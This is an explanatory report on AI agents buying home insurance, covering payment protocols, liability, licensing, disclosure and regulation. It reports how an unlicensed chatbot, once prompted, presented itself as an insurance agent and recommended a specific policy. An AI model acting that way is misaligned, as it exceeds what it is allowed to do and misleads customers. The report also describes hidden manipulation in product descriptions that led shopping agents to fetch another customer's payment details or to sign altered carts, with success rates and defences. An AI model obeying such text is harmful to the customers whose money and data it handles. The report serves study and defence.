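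AP2 puts far fewer limits on the purchase itself. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines only two, on which merchants may sell and which items they may include. Neither covers a deductible, an exclusion or a start date, so without further limits the February policy passes every check. The item limit also relies on product identifiers, which works for goods such as shoes, but an insurance quote may not exist yet when the homeowner signs. AP2 lets others add limits if they define the format and how to check it. Insurers could agree on a "latest start date" or "highest deductible" limit, but they would also have to include the same terms in the checkout they sign.

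AP2 specifies the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50. Its budget field takes any number, and AP2 doesn't specify whether that number is in dollars or cents, so one company's software could write a $2,400 budget as 240000 and another's could read it as $240,000.

### Other payment schemes

| Scheme | How it works | Use for a home premium |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe's standard for checkout inside an AI app, with a payment token limited by merchant, amount and time | Limits the payment but doesn't check the cover |
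| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard's signed record of what the customer allowed | Useful evidence, if the record includes the policy's terms |
| Know-Your-Agent | Planned common standards from Visa, Mastercard and Ant International for recognising AI agents | Helps the insurer identify the assistant |
| x402 | A server answers a request with "402 Payment Required", and the AI agent sends the request again with a signed payment | Better suited to small purchases, such as a report on the roof |

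OpenAI and Stripe's protocol has the same initials as the Agent Commerce Protocol, an unrelated escrow system from Virtuals Protocol that Mao and colleagues describe. Verifiable Intent overlaps more with AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent becomes evidence that others can check. With Verifiable Intent, the merchant sees only the purchase details and the card network sees only the payment details.

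The card companies are still building much of this. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reported in September that each company would keep its own risk controls under the shared framework. In October, EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, was developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the customer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026)). Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so for now the homeowner's assistant would probably pay with an ordinary card.

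### Tests of replay and manipulation

In a replay attack, someone uses a valid approval a second time. Under AP2, the companies that check a closed mandate should reject it if it has expired or has already been used. AP2 also forbids the assistant to present another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. The assistant therefore has to wait after a timeout, which also reduces the risk of buying two policies. But this rule only works if the assistant follows it, and AP2 treats AI agents as potential attackers, so the credential provider and the insurer should keep their own lists of used mandates.

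Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and scored them out of 10, with 7 or more counting as high. Replay scored 6.3 with one AI agent and 6.7 when several could use the same approval at once. Feeding the agent false information before anyone signs scored 7.2. They demonstrated attacks for all eight high-scoring threats on a system they built. The scores rank threats before a company adds its own protections and don't estimate how often attacks happen.

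*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured three attacks in which a merchant hides manipulation in a product description. The tests used small Gemini models and AP2's sample shopping agent, which sets no limits in its mandates.

| Attack | What the text gets the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Fetch another customer's payment details | 90% |
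| Branded | Sign for a cart that differs from the listing | 56% |
| Selection | Choose a dearer product because of a false claim, such as that the cheaper one is out of stock | 73.3% |

The researchers refined the wording against an undefended system, so these rates show what a determined seller could achieve. The selection attack worked to some degree on all 17 Google models they tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. The attack text contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help much.

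The proposed defence ties each lookup of payment details to the customer's own session and compares the signed cart with what the merchant displayed. It blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. For the third, the software asks the customer to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products, unless she has set a budget. This would do little for the homeowner, because she has set one. Even if she hadn't, the software wouldn't ask her about a cheaper policy with worse cover.

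Payment or delivery can also happen without the other. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports more than 25,000 test payment requests and an audit of three software kits and four live services, which found 11 vulnerabilities. The attacks include replay and cases where the server provides the service before the payment fails. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a proposed fix called A402, which uses protected hardware to link the service and the payment so that neither can complete without the other.

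An insurer that binds a policy before the payment clears risks not being paid some of the premium. If it charges first and the binding fails, the customer may believe she has cover when she has none. Binding first is therefore safer. If an insurer charges first, its system should return the money and warn the customer at once when binding fails.

### When the law treats a payment as unauthorised

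In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. Transfers by someone she gave the means of access don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, this applies even when that person goes beyond what she allowed.

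If a customer gives an AI agent her debit card details with a $2,400 limit and it pays $2,616, her bank can probably refuse a refund. Either the agent counts as her tool and she made the payment herself, or the company running the agent made it using access she gave. When she stops using an agent, she should therefore tell her bank as well as deleting the app.

Her position is better if a criminal steals the card details from the assistant's provider, because the commentary treats access obtained through fraud or robbery as unauthorised. It is less clear in a case of prompt injection, which the regulation doesn't address. She could argue that the criminal started the transfer by planting the instructions the assistant followed, while the bank would answer that the assistant made the transfer with access she had granted.

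A separate rule caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cap doesn't protect her if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, so it often won't cover a purchase by her own assistant. She can also dispute a charge for services the seller didn't deliver as agreed. That would help if the insurer took her money and never issued a policy, but much less if it issued exactly the February policy her assistant requested.

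If she lived in Dublin, the EU's second Payment Services Directive would generally require "strong customer authentication" for an online payment. She would need two of three kinds of proof: something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as her phone) or something she is (such as a fingerprint). Her approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee, a requirement called dynamic linking. AP2's closed mandate suits this requirement well because her screen can show both. Her open mandate fits less well because the final amount isn't known when she signs it. She could still approve the correct amount and payee for a policy with the wrong start date, and the payment would meet the European standard.

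#### Recurring premiums

Many homeowners pay monthly. Under Regulation E, the customer must authorise recurring debits from her account in a signed or similarly authenticated record. If a payment will differ from the previous one, she is generally entitled to ten days' written notice, though she can agree to receive notice only when the amount falls outside a stated range. She can stop a payment by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due.

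In Europe, a series of equal payments to the same payee may need strong authentication only at the start. If the renewal raises the premium, the customer has to authenticate again, unless the insurer collects it under a mandate she has already authenticated. When the insurer collects a payment, she has eight weeks to claim a refund if the mandate didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected.

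Stopping or reversing a premium payment doesn't properly end the policy. The customer may still owe the money, and the insurer may cancel her cover. An assistant that notices an unexpected increase in the premium should ask her before blocking the payment.

### Who bears the loss from the wrong policy

The homeowner bears the $59,000 loss unless she can recover it from someone else. Her assistant requested 15 February, the insurer did as requested, and the law will probably treat the request as hers. Her best claim depends on where the error arose.

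If the assistant wrote the wrong month, she could argue that its provider broke its contract or failed to take reasonable care. The provider's terms of use will probably block or limit her claim. For example, OpenAI's terms from late 2024 capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $240. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce unconscionable terms that put all the responsibility on users. Many American states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and missing insurance money is usually such a loss.

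A producer who agrees to obtain cover must use reasonable care to get what the customer asked for. One who carelessly arranges the wrong start date may owe the homeowner what the right policy would have paid. She is therefore much better off suing a licensed firm than a software company whose liability is capped at $240. But producers generally have no duty to advise customers how much cover they need unless they have taken on that role. If the homeowner's own assistant chose the date and the producer only passed it on, her claim is weaker, though a producer who knew when the old policy ended should perhaps have noticed the gap.

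**The insurer** is responsible if her assistant sent the right date and the insurer's system changed it. It may also be responsible if its sales agent told the assistant that cover would start in January.

For that second case, her lawyer would probably cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case from British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a death in the family, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. It rejected the idea that he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

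The decision supports a claim against a company for what its own chatbot tells customers. It doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it didn't involve a customer's own AI agent, insurance wording or the liability of a model's developer.

**The model developer.** If a separate company built the language model, the homeowner may have no contract with it. Product liability law mainly covers injury and physical damage, and the model didn't cause the fire that damaged her house. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software but doesn't compensate for purely financial losses like hers.

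Courts have had few chances to decide how to divide such a loss. The main American ruling of 2026 on shopping agents, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned access to a website and did not settle other questions of liability.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

The parties could agree in advance who will pay, instead of waiting for a court to decide. Hua, Peng and colleagues proposed such a system, the Agentic Risk Standard, in *Quantifying Trust* (April 2026). Two of them work at t54.ai, which hosts the software.

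The standard separates the fee for the AI agent's work from the money the agent handles. The fee goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. The customer can also buy protection for the money itself:

1. The customer and the agent's provider sign an agreement that defines success.
2. An underwriter, which takes on the risk for a fee, sets its price and says how much collateral the provider must put up.
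3. The customer pays the underwriter, and the provider deposits the collateral.
4. The system releases the money. If an assistant is acting for the customer, it needs the approval of either the customer or the underwriter as well.
5. The evaluator checks the result. After a covered failure, the provider can lose its collateral and the underwriter pays the claim, up to an agreed limit.

If the provider won't deposit collateral, the customer can go ahead without protection, but she has to accept the risk explicitly.

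For their simulation, the researchers set the collateral $D$ and the underwriter's price $\Pi$ as follows:

$$D = \sigma M \qquad\qquad \Pi = \hat{p}\,(1-\sigma)\,M\,(1+\lambda)$$

Here $M$ is the money at stake, $\hat{p}$ is the estimated chance of failure, and $\lambda$ is the underwriter's margin. The share $\sigma$ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the estimated risk increases. In one of the tested settings, a 5% risk gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.18. At that risk, with a $2,100 premium and a 20% margin, the provider would deposit about $383 and the customer would pay about $103.

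The simulation ran 5,000 independent transactions at each setting, with an average failure rate of 15% and a typical size of about $55. With perfect risk estimates and no margin, customers bought protection in 44.6% of transactions and their average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. A 10% margin was enough to keep it solvent. At a 100% margin, only 12.6% bought protection and losses fell by 24%. An underwriter that charged no margin and missed every real risk attracted 82% of customers and lost 67,483. The reductions in customers' losses don't account for what they paid for protection, so they somewhat overstate the scheme's benefit.

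The simulation's most serious limitation for insurance is that the customer never loses more than the money moved. After the fire, the payment would be at most $2,100 against a loss of $59,000. An underwriter could agree to a higher limit, but would need to set a different price, based on the cover at stake and the chance of a fire. The simulation also reveals each failure as soon as the job ends, but an insurance mistake may come to light only after the escrow has paid out and the time for claims has passed.

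The standard would work better if the evaluator checked the policy against the customer's instructions on the day of purchase, while the insurer could still correct the February date.

### Insurance against an AI agent's mistakes

Producers usually carry errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a professional mistake makes them liable to a client. Many policies were written without AI agents in mind. If such a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may still dispute whether a purchase that software made on its own was part of the producer's "professional services".

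Some insurers have started to exclude these claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. A producer with that exclusion could lose protection because an AI agent filled in the form, even if a clerk had approved the purchase. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms, also issued optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, but they are for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage.

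Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A buyer should check what "worse than expected" means. If a sales agent got 2% of policies wrong in testing and still gets 2% wrong in use, its performance hasn't declined, and a claim from an affected customer might not qualify.

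None of this insurance belongs to the homeowner. Liability cover normally pays only what the insured company legally owes, so if a court upholds the $240 cap in the provider's terms, the provider's insurer won't owe her more than $240.

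## Licensing, disclosure and the rules on insurers' use of AI

A homeowner with the wrong policy has a better claim against a licensed producer than against a software company that caps its liability at $240. State regulators can also fine producers or revoke their licences. The homeowner therefore has good reason to care whether the company behind her AI assistant needs a licence.

### When an AI agent is selling insurance

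American states mostly take their licensing rules from NAIC's *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), a template written by the association of state insurance regulators. The rules depend on the meaning of "sell", "solicit" and "negotiate", which the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 162H* defines in the same way as the model act. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 162I* prohibits anyone from doing any of the three without a licence for that kind of insurance.

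| Verb | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sell | Exchange an insurance contract for money or its equivalent, on an insurer's behalf |
| Solicit | Try to sell insurance, or urge someone to apply to a particular company for a particular kind of cover |
| Negotiate | Discuss a particular policy's benefits or terms directly with a buyer, or advise on them, while also selling insurance or obtaining it for buyers |

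These rules apply to a "person", meaning an individual or a business entity. Software is neither, so it can't hold a licence or break the rules. A company that runs an AI agent is subject to the rules if it uses the agent to carry out any activity they cover.

The Massachusetts homeowner's assistant doesn't sell in this sense, because it acts for her and not for an insurer. But it may well solicit. If it tells her to take the $2,100 policy from a named insurer, it has urged her to apply to a particular company, and the definition doesn't require payment for the recommendation. An assistant that buys the same policy under her mandate without consulting her hasn't urged her to do anything. The definition therefore more easily covers the assistant that is careful enough to consult her, which its drafters surely didn't want.

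Whether the assistant negotiates depends on what else it can do. A chatbot that explains a water-backup endorsement isn't negotiating if it has no way to get the buyer a policy. If it has a `bind_policy` tool, it arguably obtains insurance for buyers, and the same explanation becomes negotiation. A company could change its legal position by adding that tool in a software update, even if its model's answers stayed the same.

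The company's best reply is that the assistant is the homeowner's tool, and nobody needs a licence to buy their own insurance. This is convincing for a program that runs on her own computer and earns its maker nothing from the purchase, but much less so for a company that compares policies for millions of people on its own servers and collects a payment for each sale. Treating the assistant as a tool helps to decide whose contract it is, but it does not settle whether the company needs a licence, because a human broker's purchase can also bind the customer and the broker still needs one.

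According to NAIC's *Activities Requiring Licensure*, a chapter of its handbook for regulators, being paid a fee doesn't by itself mean that someone needs a licence, though someone who needed a licence and lacked one can't accept a commission. In one of the handbook's examples, an insurer pays a trade association for each member who buys through a marketing programme. The association needs no licence because it doesn't sell, solicit or negotiate. An AI company that only hosts an insurer's app could rely on that example, but it would have trouble doing so if it also used its model to recommend which insurer users should choose.

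An insurer doesn't need a producer licence to sell its own policies through an app in ChatGPT. This exemption doesn't cover its employees or affiliates, so a person who sells for it over the phone generally does need one. An AI sales agent isn't a person, and its acts are arguably the insurer's own, so an insurer that replaced its phone staff with software might need fewer licences for the same work.

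Massachusetts has an older rule that limits this effect. The state's statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 162*, requires a licensed individual to sign every binder and policy for property or casualty insurance, directly or under a power of attorney. Software can probably attach that person's electronic signature, so the rule needn't prevent instant binding, but each policy must still carry a person's name. The same section requires a licensed agent or broker for solicitation away from the premises of an insurer, agent or broker. It is unclear whose premises a conversation between a phone and a data centre takes place on.

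Comparison sites are the easiest case. Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026) reports that Insurify is a licensed insurance agent in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Troutman's *Practical Licensing Challenges, Solutions for Producers, Brokers, Adjusters, Other Intermediaries* explains that a firm and the individuals who produce business for it generally need licences in every state where they do so. In states that license firms, the model act also requires the firm to name a licensed producer responsible for its compliance. A licence doesn't authorise its holder to commit an insurer, so a licensed marketplace still needs the insurer's permission to bind coverage.

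### The European and British tests

The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 is broader. It covers advising on insurance contracts, proposing them, doing other preparatory work, concluding them and helping to administer them. It expressly includes websites that compare or rank policies if the customer can then buy one, directly or indirectly. Providing information doesn't count unless the provider takes further steps to help conclude a contract. A company other than an insurer must register as an intermediary if it distributes insurance for remuneration, which includes any economic benefit.

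In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the orders made under it define which activities need authorisation from the FCA, a boundary known as the "perimeter". For insurance, these activities include advising on the merits of a particular policy, arranging one, buying one as someone's agent and helping to administer one. As in the EU, a firm needs authorisation only if it does this for remuneration.

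| Case | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| A personal agent that binds policies | Its provider probably has to register if it earns anything from the purchases | Its provider probably needs authorisation on the same condition |
| An insurer's app inside a chatbot | The insurer is already authorised; the chatbot company may be doing preparatory work | The insurer is already authorised; the chatbot company may be arranging, unless it only carries messages |
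| A comparison site where customers can buy | It must register | It needs authorisation |

General subscriptions are harder to classify. Suppose the homeowner lived in Dublin and paid $20 a month for an assistant that also booked restaurants and answered her email. Filling in an application and binding a policy are plainly further steps, but it is debatable whether any of the $20 is payment for insurance distribution. A regulator would have a much easier case if the provider took a commission or charged extra for an insurance feature.

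British insurers have their own reason to check which AI agents they sell through. If a contract results from an unauthorised firm's regulated activities, the customer can generally refuse to be bound by it and recover her money, unless a court thinks it fair to enforce the contract. The insurer doesn't have the same choice, so it could cover her for a year and then have to argue about the premium.

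Such sales could become numerous. *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app* (Hughes, 2026) reported in March that Aviva was about to become the first major British insurer with an app in ChatGPT. By May, hundreds more were in development and awaiting OpenAI's approval, according to an insurance-technology founder cited in *Hundreds of ChatGPT insurance apps set to go live soon* (Hughes, 2026). Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer* lists the comparison site MoneySuperMarket's app among those already live. That app puts a regulated comparison inside a chatbot that another company runs.

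### Where information becomes advice

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell used two prompts to ask a chatbot about car insurance in Austin. The first described the car and driving habits and asked what insurance to get. The chatbot gave average Texas prices, recommended full coverage, named some insurers to try and suggested a comparison tool. The lawyers thought this was close to what Forbes or NerdWallet publishes for general readers.

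The second prompt told the chatbot to act as the user's personal insurance agent and said the user would rely on its guidance. The chatbot readily identified itself as an insurance agent. It recommended a specific policy and level of cover, estimated the price at $75 to $110 a month and explained why the policy suited someone who works from home. As far as the lawyers knew, the company behind the chatbot had no producer licence. They thought an objective reviewer could conclude that the chatbot was trying to sell one insurer's policy.

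Under the American definitions, the second answer looks like soliciting but probably not negotiating, since the chatbot couldn't obtain a policy for anyone. The first answer may be closer to soliciting than the lawyers suggest, because the chatbot told the user which companies to start with, though asking for a quote isn't the same as applying.

Here the user's wording seems to have changed how the law treats the answer, but a company can't hold a licence for only some of its conversations. The company could get licensed, stop its AI model from recommending particular insurers, or pass such questions to a licensed firm. It might also cite a drafting note in the model act, under which lawyers, tax advisers and financial planners aren't soliciting when they give general insurance advice alongside their other services, though a named policy with a monthly price is hard to describe as general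 advice.

In the EU, advice means a personal recommendation about one or more insurance contracts. The homeowner's assistant could go from giving information to giving advice within a few sentences.

| What the assistant tells her | Information or advice? |
|---|---|
| Standard home policies usually exclude water that backs up through a drain | Information |
| Two of these three policies include water backup | Information, though a comparison that leads to a purchase is still distribution in the EU |
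| This is the cheapest policy that meets your conditions | Mostly information, since she set the conditions |
| Your basement is finished, so take the $2,100 policy | Advice |

*Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* (Bolivar) describes a J.D. Power study in which 37% of insurance customers who used AI to research their cover changed their policy because of what they learned.

Apps inside chatbots can make it unclear who is giving the advice. Insurify says users of its ChatGPT plugin can ask "How much coverage do I need?" Insurify has the licence, but OpenAI's model may write some or all of the answer. Husch Blackwell's *Deploying AI as a Tool for Your Insurance Business* argues that licensed firms and individuals can't outsource their licensed duties to an AI system, and that the producer is liable. Its example is an agency whose staff pass on an AI tool's recommendations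 without checking them, until customers complain of inadequate cover and the regulator opens an inquiry. By that reasoning, Insurify would be liable for advice given through its plugin. Liability is less clear if the user closes the plugin and then asks ChatGPT the same question.

### What has to reach the customer

If the homeowner lived in Dublin, the insurer or intermediary would have to tell her before she bought who it was, whether it gave advice, and how she could complain. An intermediary would also have to tell her whether it represented her or the insurer and how it was paid.

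It would then have to apply the demands-and-needs test. The distributor uses information from the customer to work out what she wants and needs, puts this in writing, and may propose only contracts consistent with those wants and needs. If the distributor also gives advice, it must explain why a particular product would best meet her needs.

Her instruction to her assistant specifies a $1,000 deductible and water-backup cover, which is a fair statement of her demands and needs. But a `bind_policy` call that contains only a quote number, a price and a date gives the insurer none of this. An insurer that sells to personal agents in Europe should therefore ask for the customer's preferred deductible and add-on covers as inputs to its quote tool. A policy with a $5,000 deductible would then clearly fail the demands-and-needs test. Without those inputs, the insurer could claim it didn't know what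 she wanted.

She would also have to receive the Insurance Product Information Document, a standard summary that normally fits on two sides of A4. It covers what the policy insures and excludes, the sum insured, her obligations, the contract's dates and how to end it. It doesn't have to include the premium, but she would need both the summary and the price to make a sound purchase.

The standard summary is still useful when a customer has an AI agent, because every insurer's summary follows the same order and she can easily check the agent's account against it. The agent may often explain the policy better than the summary does, since it can read the whole policy and pick out the parts that matter to her. An insurer should send the summary directly to the customer as well as to her agent. Otherwise it relies on software it doesn't control to deliver a document that the law requires her to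 have.

American home insurance has no general equivalent of the test or the summary. State laws forbid insurers and producers from misrepresenting a policy's terms. The NAIC model act requires a producer who represents the customer, or takes a fee from her, to disclose any payment from the insurer and get her acknowledgement before she buys, though states have adopted this rule unevenly. None of these rules clearly requires an unlicensed personal agent to show a customer the deductible.

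### Insurify's block on Muse

On 23 September 2026, Insurify announced that it had cut off Meta's assistant Muse from its comparison platform in a dispute over this kind of information. *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta’s Personal AI Agent Muse* (Hemenway, 2026) gives the company's reasons. Insurify said that Muse presented insurers' prices without the accompanying limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility conditions and disclosures, so shoppers couldn't make an informed decision. It also said that the scraped information created a shopping experience outside its consumer protections.

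Giorgos Zacharia, Insurify's co-founder and co-chief executive, said that a price without the rest of the quote was only "a number" and didn't allow a fair comparison. He said the company supported AI agents that kept this information and left the consumer in control. A spokesperson said that the standard applied to any AI agent and that Insurify had no exclusive arrangement with ChatGPT. The company offered to work with Meta on an integration that met its requirements for privacy, security and informed choice.

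The homeowner's case shows why the complaint is reasonable. A list with two policies at $2,100 and $2,250 makes the first look better. But if the first has a $5,000 deductible and the second a $1,000 one, a burst pipe costs her $4,000 more under the cheaper policy, which is more than 26 years of savings on the premium. However, Hemenway's article includes no reply from Meta and no example of what Muse displayed, so it gives only Insurify's account of a competitor for the customer's attention.

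Blocking Muse also protected Insurify's business. Insurify's users buy through its own agency or go from its comparison to an insurer's site. If Muse can collect the prices and take the customer straight to the insurer, Insurify may earn nothing for the comparison. Insurify was already offering quotes inside ChatGPT on terms it had agreed to.

Allstate's shares fell 5.5% on 22 September, the day before the block, as investors considered what Muse might do to companies that profit when customers don't shop around, according to 金融界's Chinese market report *Meta(META.US)Muse掀起“AI颠覆交易” 金融、保险、旅游股集体下挫* (2026). Goldman Sachs named insurance among the sectors to watch. A comparison site is in an odd position because it earns money when people shop around, but only if they use its site.

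The two motives are compatible. If Insurify refused an AI agent that shows every deductible and exclusion but then buys directly from the insurer, consumer protection would be a weak explanation.

On 9 October, Insurify (2026) announced that it was joining Sierra, which builds AI agents for customer service, and other technology companies to work on AI-powered insurance shopping. By 3 December, according to PYMNTS, both Insurify and its rival The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal agents, subject to conditions. The reopening suggests that Insurify objected more to uncontrolled access than to AI agents themselves, but it fits the commercial explanation equally well, since conditions can protect a marketplace's income as well as its disclosures.

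Meeting Insurify's demand could also bring Muse closer to needing a licence. A list of prices includes little about "substantive benefits, terms or conditions", but explaining the limits and deductibles of particular policies is closer to negotiating, at least if Muse can also obtain the policy. A rule requiring assistants to show full terms would work better if regulators also made clear that showing them doesn't by itself require a licence.

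### What American regulators expect of insurers

Licensing and disclosure rules cover the sale of insurance. Regulators have also told insurers how to manage the AI systems they use, including those that sell policies. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on this in December 2023, and Bolivar reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. have adopted it.

The Massachusetts Division of Insurance issued its version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*, in 2024. Its central point is that existing law applies whatever tools an insurer uses. The law therefore still applies when an AI sales agent misstates what a policy covers.

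The bulletin tells each insurer to have a written programme for its AI systems, with senior managers responsible for it and accountable to the board. The programme should cover every stage of a policy, from marketing to claims, and every stage of an AI system, including updates and retirement. It should also provide for telling affected consumers that AI is in use. Controls should be stricter where the possible harm is greater, and should reflect how much people are involved in the final decision. An AI agent that binds policies with no human involved should therefore face stricter controls than one that drafts letters for a clerk.

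The programme helps customers only to a limited extent because it aims to prevent an "Adverse Consumer Outcome", which means a decision that harms a consumer by breaking the standards the Division enforces. If the homeowner's assistant buys a policy with a $5,000 deductible that the insurer quoted correctly, she may be worse off, but the insurer probably hasn't broken any standard.

For AI systems from outside companies, the insurer should check the supplier and, "where appropriate and available", get contract terms that allow audits and require the supplier to help with regulators' inquiries. A regional insurer may not be able to get audit rights from OpenAI, and the wording seems to allow for that. The section doesn't fit a customer's own assistant well, because the insurer didn't choose or buy the assistant and has no contract with its maker, yet relies on the answers it sends.

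Regulators are now working out how to inspect insurers' use of AI. The Massachusetts bulletin lists documents that examiners may request, starting with the written programme and evidence that the insurer adopted it. Twelve states are piloting a common evaluation tool, according to Bolivar. In *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, Fenwick expected regulators to start using the tool in examinations during 2026, and a draft model law on third-party data and models to follow. Such a law could regulate suppliers directly, whereas the bulletin reaches them only through their contracts with insurers.

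New York goes further on discrimination. In Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, the state's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test whether outside data and AI systems have disproportionate effects on protected groups in underwriting or pricing. An insurer that finds such an effect needs a lawful and fair reason for it and must look for a less discriminatory alternative. It can't rely only on a supplier's assurance that a model doesn't discriminate. The letter would cover a model that estimated the condition of the homeowner's roof from aerial photographs, but not a sales agent that described the policy wrongly.

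Colorado has put similar duties into a binding regulation on governance and testing. The regulation first applied to life insurance. Since October 2025 it has also covered private car insurance and health plans, but not home insurance.

### Guidance in Europe, Britain and Singapore

EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisory authority, published an opinion on AI in August 2025. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most of those used for home insurance. EIOPA asks for measures in proportion to the risk, covering fairness, data, records, explanations, human oversight and security. The insurer stays responsible for AI systems that others supply to it.

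In September 2025, the FCA said it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The most important for a sales agent is probably the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to support their understanding. Unlike the Massachusetts bulletin, it also covers outcomes that break no other rule. If an insurer's own data showed that customers' AI agents regularly bought policies with unsuitable deductibles, the insurer would have trouble defending inaction. The Mills Review predicts that AI agents will switch customers' policies, but it is a report to the FCA and creates no duties.

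The Competition and Markets Authority's 2026 guidance on AI agents explains consumer law that already applies to businesses. The guidance isn't binding, but the authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law.

Singapore's information technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends setting limits before deployment on what an agent can access, making particular people accountable, adding technical controls and telling users what they remain responsible for. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises insurers, consulted in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines that expressly cover AI agents. The Authority's guidelines aren't law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses that firm's risk.

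| Document | Legal force | Does it reach an AI agent that sells home insurance? |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin and the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's version | Guidance on binding state law | Yes, if an insurer uses it |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | Guidance on binding state law | Only its underwriting and pricing |
| Colorado's governance regulation | Binding | No |
| EIOPA's opinion | Not binding; addressed to national supervisors | Yes |
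| FCA's Consumer Duty | Binding | Yes, if an authorised firm uses it |
| Competition and Markets Authority guidance | Guidance on binding consumer law | Yes, if a business uses it |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary | Yes |

Almost all of these documents address companies that sell. If the homeowner's personal agent comes from a company that has no licence and does no insurance business, she must rely mainly on general consumer law and her contract with that company.

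### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act is binding in every EU member state, but the only insurance use it classes as high-risk is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Home, car, travel and pet insurance are not included. Credit scoring is also classed as high-risk, so the same AI company could face stricter rules for a loan tool than for a home insurance tool.

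A life insurer's sales agent can be a borderline case. If it only passes the customer's answers to a separate pricing system, that system may be high-risk while the agent isn't. But if the customer types "I had some heart trouble in 2019" and the agent has to decide which medical category that belongs to, the agent is arguably assessing the risk itself. A personal agent that only shops for life insurance doesn't assess or price anyone on an insurer's behalf, so it seems to fall outside the high-risk category.

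These are the main dates after the July 2026 amendment:

| Date | Rules that apply | Effect on insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices | No seller may use AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Covers chatbots that sell any kind of insurance |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for this group of high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 | Covers life and health pricing, and credit scoring |

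From December 2027, companies that use these life, health and credit systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using them. The duties on oversight and logs start on the same date.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI doesn't apply where this is already obvious. It is also written as if a person were present, but there may be no one to receive the notice when the homeowner's assistant talks to an insurer's sales agent. The insurer could, with almost no effort, include the notice as a field in its first reply, and the assistant could pass it on with the quote. The homeowner would then know that no underwriter or clerk had looked at her house.

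### AI agents that place orders for shares

American securities regulators have also mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or take many steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggested monitoring their access, recording their actions and deciding where a person should step in, but it created no new duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission had withdrawn a proposed rule on brokers' use of predictive technology in June 2025. Its existing market access rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders above preset limits, whether a person or a program sent them. A broker whose own AI system recommends a share to a retail customer must also act in the customer's best interest,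 but usually has no such duty if the customer's AI agent chooses the share. A European insurer must check that a policy fits the customer's needs even when the customer's own AI assistant chose it.

### Who is accountable for each act

This table applies the rules to the homeowner's policy in Massachusetts and notes where Europe asks for more.

| Act | Who needs a licence | What the customer should be told | Who is accountable |
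|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | The insurer, as an insurer; a marketplace, as a producer | The price, limits, deductible and main exclusions; in the EU, also who the seller is | The insurer for the price; the marketplace for how it presents it |
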